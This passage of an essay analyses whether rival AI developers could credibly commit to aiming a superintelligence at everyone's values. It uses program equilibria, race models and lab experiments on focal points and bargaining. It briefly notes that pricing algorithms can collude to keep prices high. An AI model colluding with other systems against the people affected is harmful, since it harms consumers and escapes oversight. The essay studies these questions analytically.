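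Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space would make both programs defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that looks at behaviour instead. In, say, 1 per cent of cases it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two of these programs would run nested simulations of each other until one simulated program cooperated without simulating further, and all the programs above it would then copy that answer. Against a program that always defected, it would cooperate only 1 per cent of the time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

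Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that the same mathematics can describe institutions that are transparent to each other. Real companies are far less transparent, since no developer can simulate its rival's board of directors.

### What a developer would have to show and give up

If two developers could hand in programs to act for them, either would lose by switching to a program that departed from the agreement. Its rival's program would depart in response, and the developer's average payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The payoff falls because the rival might win the race, so this deters departure only while both could still win. A developer that put its own chance of winning above 60 per cent would expect to do better with no agreement.

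To take part, a developer would have to show its rival the complete procedure that will choose its AI's target, including who can change that procedure. A company charter isn't enough if the directors can amend it later. The rival would also need to know that the developer will run this procedure and has no hidden second project, and it would need some technical check that the finished AI has the promised target. Showing all this might give the rival what it needs to win the race.

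Before anyone knew who had won, the developer would then have to give up the power to change the procedure. Nobody can yet write CEV as a program, so for now a developer could bind itself only to a description, which it would have to interpret later. Yudkowsky warns that even honest programmers might try one workable version after another until they found one that especially suited them, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries, which he calculates would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A winner bound only to "CEV" could privately try thousands of versions.

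Giving up control also makes mistakes harder to correct. An off switch would help, but a winner that could stop its AI and start again would get another chance each time to choose whose values the AI serves.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more gradual approach, based on nuclear disarmament. The two sides take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has given one up before giving up its next. This requires an order of steps in which neither side ever gains by stopping. Determining whether such an order exists is computationally hard in general, but cooperation is always attainable if the players can also rule out particular ways of choosing at random. Developers might take turns adding lines of code that close off ways of departing from the promise. They would have to finish before anyone won the race, because a winner who still had a way to depart could use it.

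### Choosing which commitment to adopt

None of these methods makes it worthwhile for ordinary self-interested developers to cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter and Gauthier assume players who reason or behave differently, and readable programs make the players' choices conditional. Salience can help only after one of these changes, when developers can cooperate but have to settle on how.

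Oesterheld illustrates this with a variation on another of Hofstadter's games. A trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to everyone who replies, but only if exactly five of them do. They can't communicate. If they all reason identically, their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of one in four, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before looking, each person can decide to reply only if the number is between 1 and 5, because that is the most obvious set of five. The person with number 12 has no reason to cheat, since a sixth reply would leave everyone with nothing.

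An obvious target could similarly help developers that exchanged programs. If each wrote its own definition of "everyone", their programs might fail to match even though the developers meant the same thing. Using a well-known published text would solve that problem. One LessWrong commenter suggested that two players might even treat a shared way of making decisions as a kind of focal point, if each could prove that its own way was equivalent to the shared one.

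But programs can support many agreements besides the all-humanity target. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any possible result of the game that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In the two-developer example, each can guarantee itself 0.5, so programs could sustain any target worth more than that to both. If an AI that served only the two developers and their friends was worth 0.7 to each, both would prefer it to the all-humanity target, and the same programs would hold them to it. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that cooperation between AI systems is sometimes bad for everyone else, as when sellers' pricing algorithms collude to keep prices high.

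## Whether sharing is worth more to a developer than trying to win

Any bargain between developers depends on how much each would get from an all-humanity target, which the two-developer example set at 0.6 only for illustration. If the true figure is close to 1, a winner has hardly any reason to break its promise, but if it is close to 0, a developer may refuse even an unbreakable pact.

### Signing a pact and keeping a promise

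Suppose a developer can sign a binding pact under which everyone stops racing and the first superintelligence serves everyone's values. Let *v* be what that outcome is worth to the developer, on a scale where its own-values target is worth 1 and its rival's is worth 0. Let *p* be its chance of winning the race if there is no pact, and *d* the chance that the race ends in a disaster, also worth 0. The developer should sign if

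*v* ≥ *p*(1 − *d*).

If *v* is 0.6 and the developer has a 70 per cent chance of winning a safe race, it refuses to sign, because racing is worth 0.7, which is more than 0.6. If the race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, racing is worth only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the developer signs.

Small changes can reverse that decision. If the pact leaves a 10 per cent risk of disaster, sharing is worth 0.54 and the developer refuses again. It also refuses if losing to the rival is worth 0.2 instead of nothing, because racing is then worth 0.608. But a developer that thinks extinction would be much worse than defeat, and values it at −1, gets only 0.36 from racing and would sign quite a poor pact.

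The rival has to sign too. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, it should accept any pact worth more than 0.24. But developers may overrate their chances. If both believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but each values racing at 0.64 and will refuse a pact worth less. A pact is more attractive when more developers are racing, because five equally matched developers would each value racing at only 0.16.

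Once a developer has won, it again chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0.6, and the risk of disaster doesn't change its choice. If the finished AI still has a 20 per cent chance of going wrong whichever target it has, the payoffs become 0.8 and 0.48, and the winner still prefers the larger. It will therefore keep an unenforced promise only if *v* is very close to 1 or a penalty makes up the difference. If *v* is 0.95, for example, a penalty of 0.05 is enough, and guilt might provide that.

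### How little a winner might lose by sharing

Most people would get less out of a second billion dollars than out of the first. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that this gives people a reason to insure one another while nobody knows who will build a superintelligence. They think additional power also matters less to people the more they have. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

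Insurance against losing is a good reason for a developer to sign a pact to share. Once the developer has won, it no longer needs that insurance and would like to take back what it promised in exchange, so it has little reason left to keep the promise.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence could make generosity very cheap, an argument that still applies after the race. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. A state might even become so rich that 0.1 per cent of its income could give the whole world an excellent quality of life. It would then hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, so its ruler would only have to care about other people a tiny bit for everyone to live well.

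But a winner that cares about strangers could do all this with an AI aimed at its own values and keep the other 99.9 per cent. Concern for others brings *v* closer to 1 only if the developer wants other people to have a say in the future as well as comfortable lives.

Diminishing returns would also have to be very steep. Suppose an all-humanity target meant dividing everything equally among eight billion people, and a person's satisfaction grew with the square root of what they owned. Someone who owned a quarter of the world would be half as satisfied as someone who owned all of it, but someone with an equal share would get only about 0.00001 of the satisfaction. For *v* to be near 1, owning more than an equal share would have to add almost no satisfaction.

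People might not run out of uses for more wealth. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that the returns to wealth may diminish less in future. There is little point in buying more entertainment than you have time to enjoy, but future wealth might buy more time. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's article adds that growth will satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

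### Goods that everyone wants a little

People with such wishes could still gain a great deal by sharing. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everybody values slightly. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the civilizations, so they all build simulations. If they agreed to build civilizations instead, each person would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and would be a thousand times better off.

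Forethought calls such civilizations a moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Each owner would most like to keep running their own simulations while everyone else builds civilizations. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem and prefers a government that can tax people. CEV might serve the same purpose as such a tax, since it acts on the wishes people share.

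The gains, however, come out of other people's galaxies. A winner that already controls all of them has nobody to trade with. Forethought's main numerical example has ten billion people and $100 trillion, and each person's payoff is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*,

where *x* is what that person spends on basic needs, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is everybody's total spending on the shared good. The last column below gives the payoffs that follow from the formula.

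| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulations | Shared good | Payoff to each person in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing | about 2.5 trillion |
| everyone equally, without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing | 260 |
| everyone equally, with an agreement | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion | 505 |

The agreement almost doubles the payoff for ordinary people. The ruler would give up 2.5 trillion for 505 by moving to the bottom row, so *v* is about two ten-billionths. A developer with these preferences would not keep a promise to share, and it should refuse to sign a pact if it has any realistic chance of winning.

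Another of Forethought's examples leads to the opposite result. Suppose each person wants only one unit of resources for private use and would spend the rest on the shared good. With ten people, a thousand units, and a shared good worth 0.05 per unit to each person, a sole ruler gets 50.95. If the ten share power and each take one unit, everyone gets 50.5, so *v* is 0.99. But someone who lost to such a ruler would still get 49.95, so people who want this little for themselves and agree on how to use the rest would have little to fight over.

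Forethought is very unsure which kind of preference people will have. It considers it reasonably likely that preferences like the ruler's will matter most, because very rich people will soon satisfy every wish that can be satisfied and spend the rest of their money on those that can't. People today often behave in yet another way, giving a fixed fraction of their income to good causes regardless of how much good each dollar does. An agreement wouldn't change what such people fund. Forethought also thinks a sole ruler might pay for shared goods after reasoning that countless similar rulers elsewhere in the universe would do the same, as Oesterheld's multiverse-wide cooperators would. But the ruler could do that without giving anyone else on Earth a say.

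### Developers who expect everyone to come round

A developer may, like Bostrom's Taliban member and Swedish Humanist, care more about being right than about resources. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that people would come to share its values, and values the outcome at 1 if they did and 0.3 if they didn't. Then *v* is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.965.

Of all the arguments for a high *v*, this one supports the proposal most because it also applies to enemies. Both men can put *v* at 0.965 and sign a pact even if each thinks he is very likely to win. The argument still holds after one of them wins, because a winner who still expected to be vindicated would gain only 0.035 by departing from the pact.

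However, the winner would have a superintelligence and could ask it how the extrapolation would turn out. If the answer was that humanity would reject the winner's values, *v* would drop from 0.965 to 0.3. A confident developer is therefore much more trustworthy before it sees the result than after, and it would have to give up the chance to look while it was still confident.

### What equal weights cost the powerful

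The commenter beneath Arbital's article expects equal weights to cause conflict because they would massively reduce the influence of many people. Those people include almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are best placed to build a superintelligence or obstruct one. A company with 5,000 employees would have less than a millionth of the total vote. The commenter asks why, if the aim is to stop people fighting, we shouldn't give each of them enough influence that they have no incentive to defect.

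Suppose two developers have a 70 and a 30 per cent chance of winning a race that carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and that each values resources in direct proportion to their quantity and cares about nobody else. They will sign an agreement that avoids the disaster if it gives them at least 56 and 24 per cent of the future, which is what they could expect from racing. That leaves at most 20 per cent for the rest of humanity, the same as the risk they avoid. If the risk were 5 per cent, they would leave at most 5 per cent.

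The sceptic in the 2025 LessWrong debate predicted a settlement roughly like this, with AI company employees and heads of state overrepresented. Habryka replied that such lopsided terms would set off a ruinous race. The same arithmetic gives some support to his view if the danger is great enough. With a 90 per cent risk of disaster, the two developers would need only a tenth of the future between them to be better off than if they raced. So this disagreement about fairness is partly a disagreement about how dangerous the race would be.

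Whether sharing is worth more also depends on who can interfere. In the calculation, everyone else gets nothing without a pact, but voters or a foreign government that could stop the winner would reduce *p* and could demand more.

The commenter doesn't claim that existing power is a fair basis for the shares either. A new dictator of the world who wanted to behave decently could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everyone with what they had. People would justifiably object to both, and the commenter sees no simple way to decide who is right.

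A developer can also put a low value on CEV without being greedy. Arbital's article describes a hypothetical case in which 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would want a world where they could own artificial people as slaves, and would enjoy it enough to override everyone else's objections. A developer that feared this would regard sharing power as a betrayal of the slaves. The article proposes giving the project's contributors a veto in response to this fear.

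### A race between teams that skimp on safety

The risk of disaster, *d*, depends on how the developers behave, though so far it has been a fixed number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry affects this risk. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

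A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then prefers its own success by *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

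*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take more precautions when skill varies widely, so that skimping makes less difference to who wins, and fewer when there is more enmity or there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. With *µ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

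| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

The three modellers were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

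Bostrom's book describes a race in which every team ends up taking no precautions. In this model, that happens only when capability hardly matters. *Superintelligence 28* explains that teams would usually take some precautions, because a team that ignores safety entirely is trying to take over a world that will be worth nothing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in the notes, doubts that safety always slows a team down. Customers may prefer careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful.

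### What a believed promise would do

Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to reduce enmity: building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and "agreeing to common aims". Aiming AI at everyone's values is a common aim, and the model can show how much agreeing to it might help.

Suppose two developers have each promised to aim their AI at everyone's values, and each thinks the other will keep its word with probability *q*. A developer that means to keep its own promise gets *v* if it wins with a working AI, and an average of *qv* if its rival does. Its enmity, as a fraction of the value of its own success, is therefore 1 − *q*. If both trust each other completely, enmity is 0 and neither has any reason to skimp on safety. If each thinks the other is as likely to cheat as not, enmity is 0.5. In the table, that much trust cuts the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero when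 neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and from 67 to 42 per cent when both teams know both.

The promise can have this effect even if it is false. A developer that secretly plans to break it, but trusts its rival to share, gets 1 from winning and 0.6 from losing, so its enmity is only 0.4. If both developers planned to break the promise but trusted each other to keep it, they would race very carefully, and the winner would take everything.

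But the model doesn't explain why developers would believe each other. In it, enmity is a fixed number, the same for every team, and no team ever learns anything about another's intentions. The model shows that trust would be valuable before the race is over, but that also gives an untrustworthy developer a reason to ask for it.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

More recent models examine whether rivals can agree to slow down. Many are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases several risks, that winning may be worth less than it seems, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

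*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but if either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Before subtracting *c*, it gains a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, which is 2. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 2, and in an assurance game if it is more.

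A trusted all-humanity target would bring *A* and *B* closer together. If they were equal, even the slightest danger would make restraint an equilibrium.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) about two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both will pause. If they fear it too little, racing is the only equilibrium, and some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. In between, they may be in an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. The smaller the winner's advantage over the loser, the less the states have to fear catastrophe for a mutual pause to hold. Roussel and colleagues think the room for such a pause is limited but growing as more people worry about losing control of AI.

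Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees about the effect of danger. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and a player that doesn't deploy AGI first will have to live with a rival's. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, so it makes no difference to the choice between leading and following. If π is the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* its value, *S* the follower's share of that value and *I* the cost of deploying it, the leader's advantage over the follower is

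(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, no longer appears in the formula. Abraham and colleagues get a different result because the countries in their model choose before the race starts, when both can still hold back and avoid the danger altogether.

Sharing works in Tan's model even though fear doesn't. If the follower gets half the prize, nobody gains by going first. Less than half can also be enough to stop players deploying sooner than would be best for the two of them together. Tan puts the necessary share at

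(1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

If the chance of safety is 80 per cent, a catastrophe costs each player 100 and deployment costs 10, the follower needs a 40 per cent share. Tan has in mind a treaty that redistributes the profits, so the model assumes that the winner actually pays.

A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to go first. If it thinks its AGI is 20 percentage points more likely to be safe, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, going first is worth an extra 20. Agreeing on the target would not remove this motive, as Bostrom noted of rivals who both sincerely intend to carry out CEV.

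Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models AI companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, and beyond a certain number they all keep racing even though each firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. However, if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

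Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race, and if it is high, the only one is for both to keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are equilibria, as in an assurance game. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

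### Slowing down and sharing are different promises

In several of these models, a selfish developer will keep a promise to slow down because breaking it would put the developer itself in danger. By the time a winner can install its own values, it no longer has to race anyone and that danger has passed. The result about speed therefore doesn't show that developers are also in an assurance game about whose values the AI will serve.

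Changing the target might itself be dangerous. Suppose a developer had prepared its AI for CEV, and switching to its own values at the last moment added a risk *r* of ruining everything. It would keep its promise if *v* was greater than 1 − *r*. A developer with a *v* of 0.6 would break its promise unless the risk was more than 40 per cent, whereas a risk of 4 per cent would deter the one that expected humanity to come round to its views.

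The technical risk may well be higher with CEV. Arbital describes CEV as much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and a developer might find a narrower goal easier to install. If choosing CEV added a 10 per cent risk of failure, even the confident developer would value keeping its promise at only 0.87, and only a penalty of more than 0.13 for breaking the promise would make it keep it.

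## How focal points and promises perform when interests conflict

Suppose a penalty or a shared danger makes every developer willing to keep an agreement about whose values its AI will serve. The developers must still choose one agreement, and they may rank the options differently. One might prefer an equal vote for each living person and another might want extra weight for whoever paid for the work, although both would accept either rather than race. Schelling thought an obvious option could settle a dispute like this, because a rational person would accept the smaller share "if the clue points that way". Economists have tested this in the laboratory, usually with students and small sums of money, and have also tested whether people keep promises they would profit from breaking.

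### Matching when nobody minds the answer

Obvious answers work very well when people have nothing to disagree about. When Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people to name mountains and car manufacturers, the answers matched far more often than they would have by chance. Janssen explains that people picking at random from *n* possible answers would match only one time in *n*.

The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes how participants coordinated their answers. People who gave the first answer that came to mind often named the year of their birth or their home town. People who earned money by matching an anonymous partner mostly named 1990, then the current year, and London. They set aside their own associations and looked for an answer that a stranger would expect of them. They lost no money by choosing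 London, since it paid no less than any other city.

### A disagreement worth ten cents

In *The Power of Focal Points is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave players a reason to prefer different answers. They asked some students to imagine meeting a partner at either the Sears Tower in Chicago or the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, each would get $100 if they chose the same building. In another, if both chose the Sears Tower, one would get $110 and the other $100, and if both chose the AT&T Building, the amounts would be reversed. Economists call this kind of game a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainment.

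Other students played for real money, choosing X or Y and earning something only if a partner in the same class chose the same letter. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report the results in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey of this research. When a match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When X paid one player an extra ten cents and Y paid the other an extra ten cents, the matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. The rate was 46 per cent when the extra was $1 and 47 per cent when it was $5.

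With ten cents at issue, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did. Many pairs failed to match because each player deferred to the other, not because of greed. With $1 or more at issue, most players chose the letter that paid them more, and this caused the mismatches.

A bigger prize might make people think harder about how to match. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested this with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, who each chose A or B once. In the unequal games, one player earned 20 per cent more if both chose A, and the other did if both chose B. The table gives the chance that two randomly selected players would match.

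| Experiment and basic prize | Equal payoffs | Unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues, $5 | 64% | 38% to 47% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, £5 | 72% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, £15 | 96% | 50% |

When payoffs were equal and the prize was largest, 47 of the 48 students chose A, but when payoffs were unequal, students did no better than chance, whatever the size of the prize. (A larger prize also widened the gap between the players' payoffs from 10p to £3, so they had more to disagree about.) The enormous stakes of a race to superintelligence might therefore do nothing to make rivals converge on a famous target if some of them prefer another.

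### Dividing discs on a table

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, tested a cue that, unlike the letter X, might seem connected with one of the players or with a reason why one should earn more. Two players saw a grid of squares on which each had a base, with discs worth money on other squares. Each player claimed discs without knowing what the other was claiming. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, they kept what they had claimed.

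A disc's position did not affect its value. In some games one disc lay near each player, and in others both discs were equally far from both players. The table shows the share of the available money a pair could expect to collect.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84% | 47% |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% |
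| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% |

Players who disagreed over £1 still did much better when they could each take the nearer disc. The advantage shrank as the disagreement grew, and when the discs were worth £10 and £1, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The label did not help Crawford's students, even when they disagreed over only ten cents. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, suggest a reason for the difference. Players who claim discs think about who takes what, and may feel that a nearby disc is their own. Someone choosing between X and Y compares two ready-made divisions, each labelled with a letter.

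An all-humanity target is more like the nearness of a disc than like the letter X, because "everyone counts once" is itself a rule about who gets what. This favours the proposal, but developers may have much more at stake than the students did. A company that would have a large say under one target and less than a millionth of the vote under another faces a situation closer to the game with discs worth £10 and £1.

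Players find it harder to coordinate when they want different outcomes, but it matters much less if one ends up better off. In *The pizza night game*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separate the two effects with a story about a couple who must meet at one of two pizzerias. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, so she will have the better evening wherever they meet, but neither prefers one pizzeria to the other. Players in this position agreed more often than players in a battle of the sexes game, even when one earned £17 and the other £4. Rival developers might likewise accept a target worth 0.9 to one and 0.5 to the other, as long as they didn't each prefer a different target.

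Yudkowsky hoped that careful teams would have nothing to fight over because they couldn't know whom CEV would favour. In another disc experiment in the survey, some players didn't know which disc was worth more to either of them, so they had no definite conflict. They still claimed the near disc significantly less often than players who knew that their interests coincided. The comparison with CEV is loose, because Bostrom's Taliban member and Humanist each feel sure of winning, and these players had no such confidence. Even so, people may coordinate less well when they don't know whether they disagree than when they know they agree.

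### Equal shares among the people present

Equal division stands out because of its payoffs, however the options are labelled. In a game devised by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players each received four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and each player wrote down a demand for a share of the £10. If the demands added up to more than £10, neither player got anything. When each held two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, the obvious alternative was to split the money £7.50 to £2.50, but 52 per cent of those with three aces still demanded £5 and only 12 per cent demanded £7.50.

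People who had contributed more were thus surprisingly willing to take an equal share, which is encouraging if you fear that the developers who pay for a superintelligence will insist on extra votes. But those players got their aces by luck, and a company that has spent billions of dollars may feel more entitled.

"Equal" can also mean several things. Alvin Roth and his co-workers had pairs of people bargain over 100 lottery tickets, with a different prize for each player. If one could win $20 and the other $5, they could split the tickets evenly or give 80 to the player with the smaller prize, so that both had the same expected winnings. Players tended towards equal expected winnings when the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts, and towards the even split otherwise. Developers who had agreed on equality could similarly disagree over whether to give people equal votes or equal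 benefits.

When people can see each other's claims and revise them, an obvious label matters even less. Isoni and three colleagues gave pairs 90 seconds to divide discs in this way. Players cared most about leaving no money unclaimed, and then about keeping the shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions did equally well on both counts. According to the American Economic Association article, in one game the player with the more valuable discs nearby earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches. In many pairs, both players claimed the same disc until one backed down just before time ran out.

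Isoni and Sugden warn that people may choose equal shares because they like equality, and that nobody has isolated how much of the effect comes from equal shares being obvious. A liking for equality would be better for the all-humanity target, because it would give a winner a reason to keep the promise, and merely finding equal shares obvious would not.

However, the players were sharing with each other. If two developers treated each other as these students did, each might take half of the future and leave nothing for the other eight billion people. The students could also veto a greedy division by claiming the same disc. The survey describes a similar veto in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers most often offer half, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. A developer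 that has won, by contrast, doesn't need anyone else to accept its offer.

People who expect to meet again can also be fair by taking turns, but two developers can't take turns at building the first superintelligence. In *Compromise or Alternation? (2026)*, an experiment with 96 students at Tsinghua University, each pair played one of three versions of a game for 20 rounds at a time. In the most unequal version, they could agree on 250 tokens for one player and 50 for the other, on the reverse, or on 100 each. The two players chose the same option in 87 per cent of rounds, but settled on 100 each in only 12 per cent. The most common strategy was to take turns at getting 250, which gave each player 150 on average.

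### When one player speaks

A single message can help players coordinate when a label can't. The survey describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and three colleagues (1993) in which one player earned 600 points and the other 200 if they agreed on the first player's favourite option, and the reverse if they agreed on the second player's. Without communication, pairs agreed on the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 96 per cent when the first player could send a message saying which option they would choose, although nothing obliged them to follow it. The rate was 62 per cent when no message was sent but both players knew that the first player would choose first, even though the second player couldn't see the choice.

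The sender had no reason to lie, just as Susan had none when she told Roberto which restaurant she was going to. If there were several agreements that every developer would keep, a clear announcement by one developer might therefore do more than CEV's fame to settle which one they chose. But the messages led pairs to the sender's favourite outcome, so a developer that was leading the race and spoke first might draw its rivals towards a target that favoured itself.

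### Obvious choices that are not equilibria

In all of these games, once the players had agreed, neither could gain by switching alone. Salience might still have some influence when one of them could. In *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices*, Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2008) imagine two people who have arranged to meet in a crowded square in the rain. The fountain in the middle is the obvious spot, but if one of them goes there, the other would do better to watch it from a nearby bar.

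An experiment in Barcelona tested the idea in 26 sessions of 18 students. Each student chose a row or a column of a large table in which 30 cells paid both players 100 points, worth €10 in the first game. In most sessions, one of these cells stood out because it paid only 46, 87 or 99. A player who expected the other to aim for that cell could earn more by aiming for a different one. The odd cell still attracted choices, and it helped players reach closely related cells that paid 100.

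So salience can affect choices even outside equilibria. But these students had the same interests and were unsure what their partners would do, so it made sense to settle for 99 points to improve their chance of matching. A winning developer doesn't face that uncertainty and doesn't need to match anyone.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues came closer to the winner's temptation in a 2025 experiment, in which 100 people played 24 disc games under a new rule that let each player keep any disc only they had claimed. Claiming every disc could never reduce a player's earnings, and it increased them if the other player left something unclaimed. But if the other player claimed only their own half, claiming everything earned nothing extra and left the other player with nothing. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the game, with a majority doing so in only four games.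 Most of the rest claimed one of the shares closest to an equal division. Isoni and colleagues take this as evidence of team reasoning, in which people ask what would be best for the pair.

Many people, then, won't grab everything when doing so gains them nothing against a partner who holds back. But the winner in the two-developer example gains 0.4 by departing, so its position is more like a prisoner's dilemma. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of experiments on that game and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results. Self-interest predicted the wrong effect for the size of the stakes and left out influences such as the content of the instructions.

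Researchers who pool the results of such experiments find that communication also raises cooperation considerably, and that talking face to face has more than twice the effect of written messages. This contradicts the simple theory, in which a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is worthless however the players deliver it.

A written promise can be much weaker. In Charness's experiment in Barcelona, students could only send notes, and they mostly kept their word in a stag hunt but rarely in a prisoner's dilemma.

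A company charter is more like one of those notes than a conversation. The heads of rival laboratories can meet in person and might come to feel bound by what they tell each other, but different people may be in charge by the time somebody wins.

### From students to companies and states

None of these experiments put more than a modest sum at risk, and nobody can run one with the future at stake. The available evidence gives little support to the hope that people who disagree will coordinate better when the stakes are higher. It also doesn't prove that higher stakes always make people more selfish, since Sally found that their effect in the prisoner's dilemma was not the one expected from self-interest.

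Companies and states also decide in groups. In an experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng (2019), which the survey reviews, two-person groups chose the obvious option in a battle of the sexes game more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff difference was small. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) had groups play a game of bluff in which each side risked a loss but could gain if the other conceded. They varied both group size and voting rules, because their theory predicts that a group's voting rule affects its decision. A board that needs unanimity to abandon a promise might therefore behave differently from a single founder with the same payoffs.

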